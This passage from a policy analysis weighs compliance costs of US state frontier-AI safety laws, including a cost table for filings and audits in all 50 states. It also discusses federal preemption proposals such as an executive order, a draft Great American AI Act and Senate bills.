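The worry is more serious if many more states pass such laws. The table shows what a large developer would pay if all 50 states had frontier laws, assuming California's paperwork takes 1,140 hours a year (the high estimate used earlier) and each additional state adds a fifth of that.

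| Requirement in all 50 states | Yearly cost | Share of $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Similar paperwork, mostly reused | $4.9 million | 0.05% |
| Separate paperwork written from scratch | $22.5 million | 0.25% |
| A separate audit for each state | $224 million | 2.5% |

A leading developer could easily afford to file separate paperwork in all 50 states, but a separate audit for each state would be expensive. If states accepted each other's audits, the developer would avoid nearly all of that cost.

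AB 1 would make the existing laws less alike. California would have a lower compute threshold and a research-spending test, while New York and Illinois would keep their present thresholds, so a company could have full duties in California and none in the other two states. The incident deadlines would also diverge. The complaint about differing laws therefore applies better to what California might do next than to the three current acts.

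### Frontier laws are a small part of the total

Claims about a state "patchwork" often rely on much larger numbers. The White House cited more than 1,000 state AI bills when it attacked state regulation in December 2025, but most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, on subjects ranging from ownership of AI-generated content to the use of robots to harass people. The count also includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the government's power to restrict computing.

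Only three states have passed full frontier safety laws. According to Wilson Sonsini, Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Tallies of AI legislation can include laws and bills on other subjects. California's list of its AI laws also covers companion chatbots, deepfakes, fraud, workers and privacy. On the day AB 1 and SB 27 were introduced, another legislator introduced a bill on the sale of sensitive personal data and one on workers' information. The same tally could include all four, though only AB 1 and SB 27 concern the assessment of frontier models.

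Start-ups have reason to complain about some of the other laws. Even a small company that sells hiring software in 20 states may have to follow several sets of rules on discrimination and disclosure, and repealing SB 53 would not help it.

### Federal proposals

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump argued that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order did not estimate what the state laws cost, and its argument about start-ups is weaker for frontier AI laws, which exempt most of them.

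An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By July 2026 the federal government had not challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which thought the Illinois law might be more open to a challenge because it requires audits.

Congress has the clearer power to preempt, or displace, state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it. If Congress passed it in July 2027, it could suspend Illinois's audits until July 2030, two and a half years after they were due to begin. But it appears to leave in place the far more numerous laws about how people use AI, so most state AI laws would remain.

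Federal preemption of state AI laws would not necessarily make the rules lighter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. They were also discussing a role for federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Under that bill, a developer would deal with one government instead of three but could face much longer delays.

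Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such lawsuits could cost developers far more than any report they have to file.

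### Should one federal rule replace the state laws?

The better arguments for preemption concern who sets policy and what states may require later. Frontier models are available everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect set national policy. If California capped research computing, people in other states would get slower progress without having voted for it. Federal agencies also have the classified information needed to judge some weapons risks. If many states began to require their own audits, a single national audit would save a substantial amount of money.

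The savings today would be small, because developers can already reuse most of their work. Preemption could also remove state duties before federal ones are ready. Three years is a long time in AI, and White writes that Congress seems unable to compromise on the subject. Ziosi and colleagues add that SB 53 produces evidence about risks and safety practices that could help Congress write a better law. A long suspension would cut off much of that evidence.

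Adopting SB 53 nationally would solve the problem of differing state laws, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act cannot easily be updated and that federal agencies should have the power to set and enforce standards. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, only Congress could correct its gaps.

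States can also remove duplicate work without preemption by accepting compliance with a federal standard. California and New York already allow this for incident reports. Illinois allows it more widely, but only if the federal standard has equivalent risk assessments and audits. A developer that relies on the federal standard but fails to meet it also violates Illinois law.
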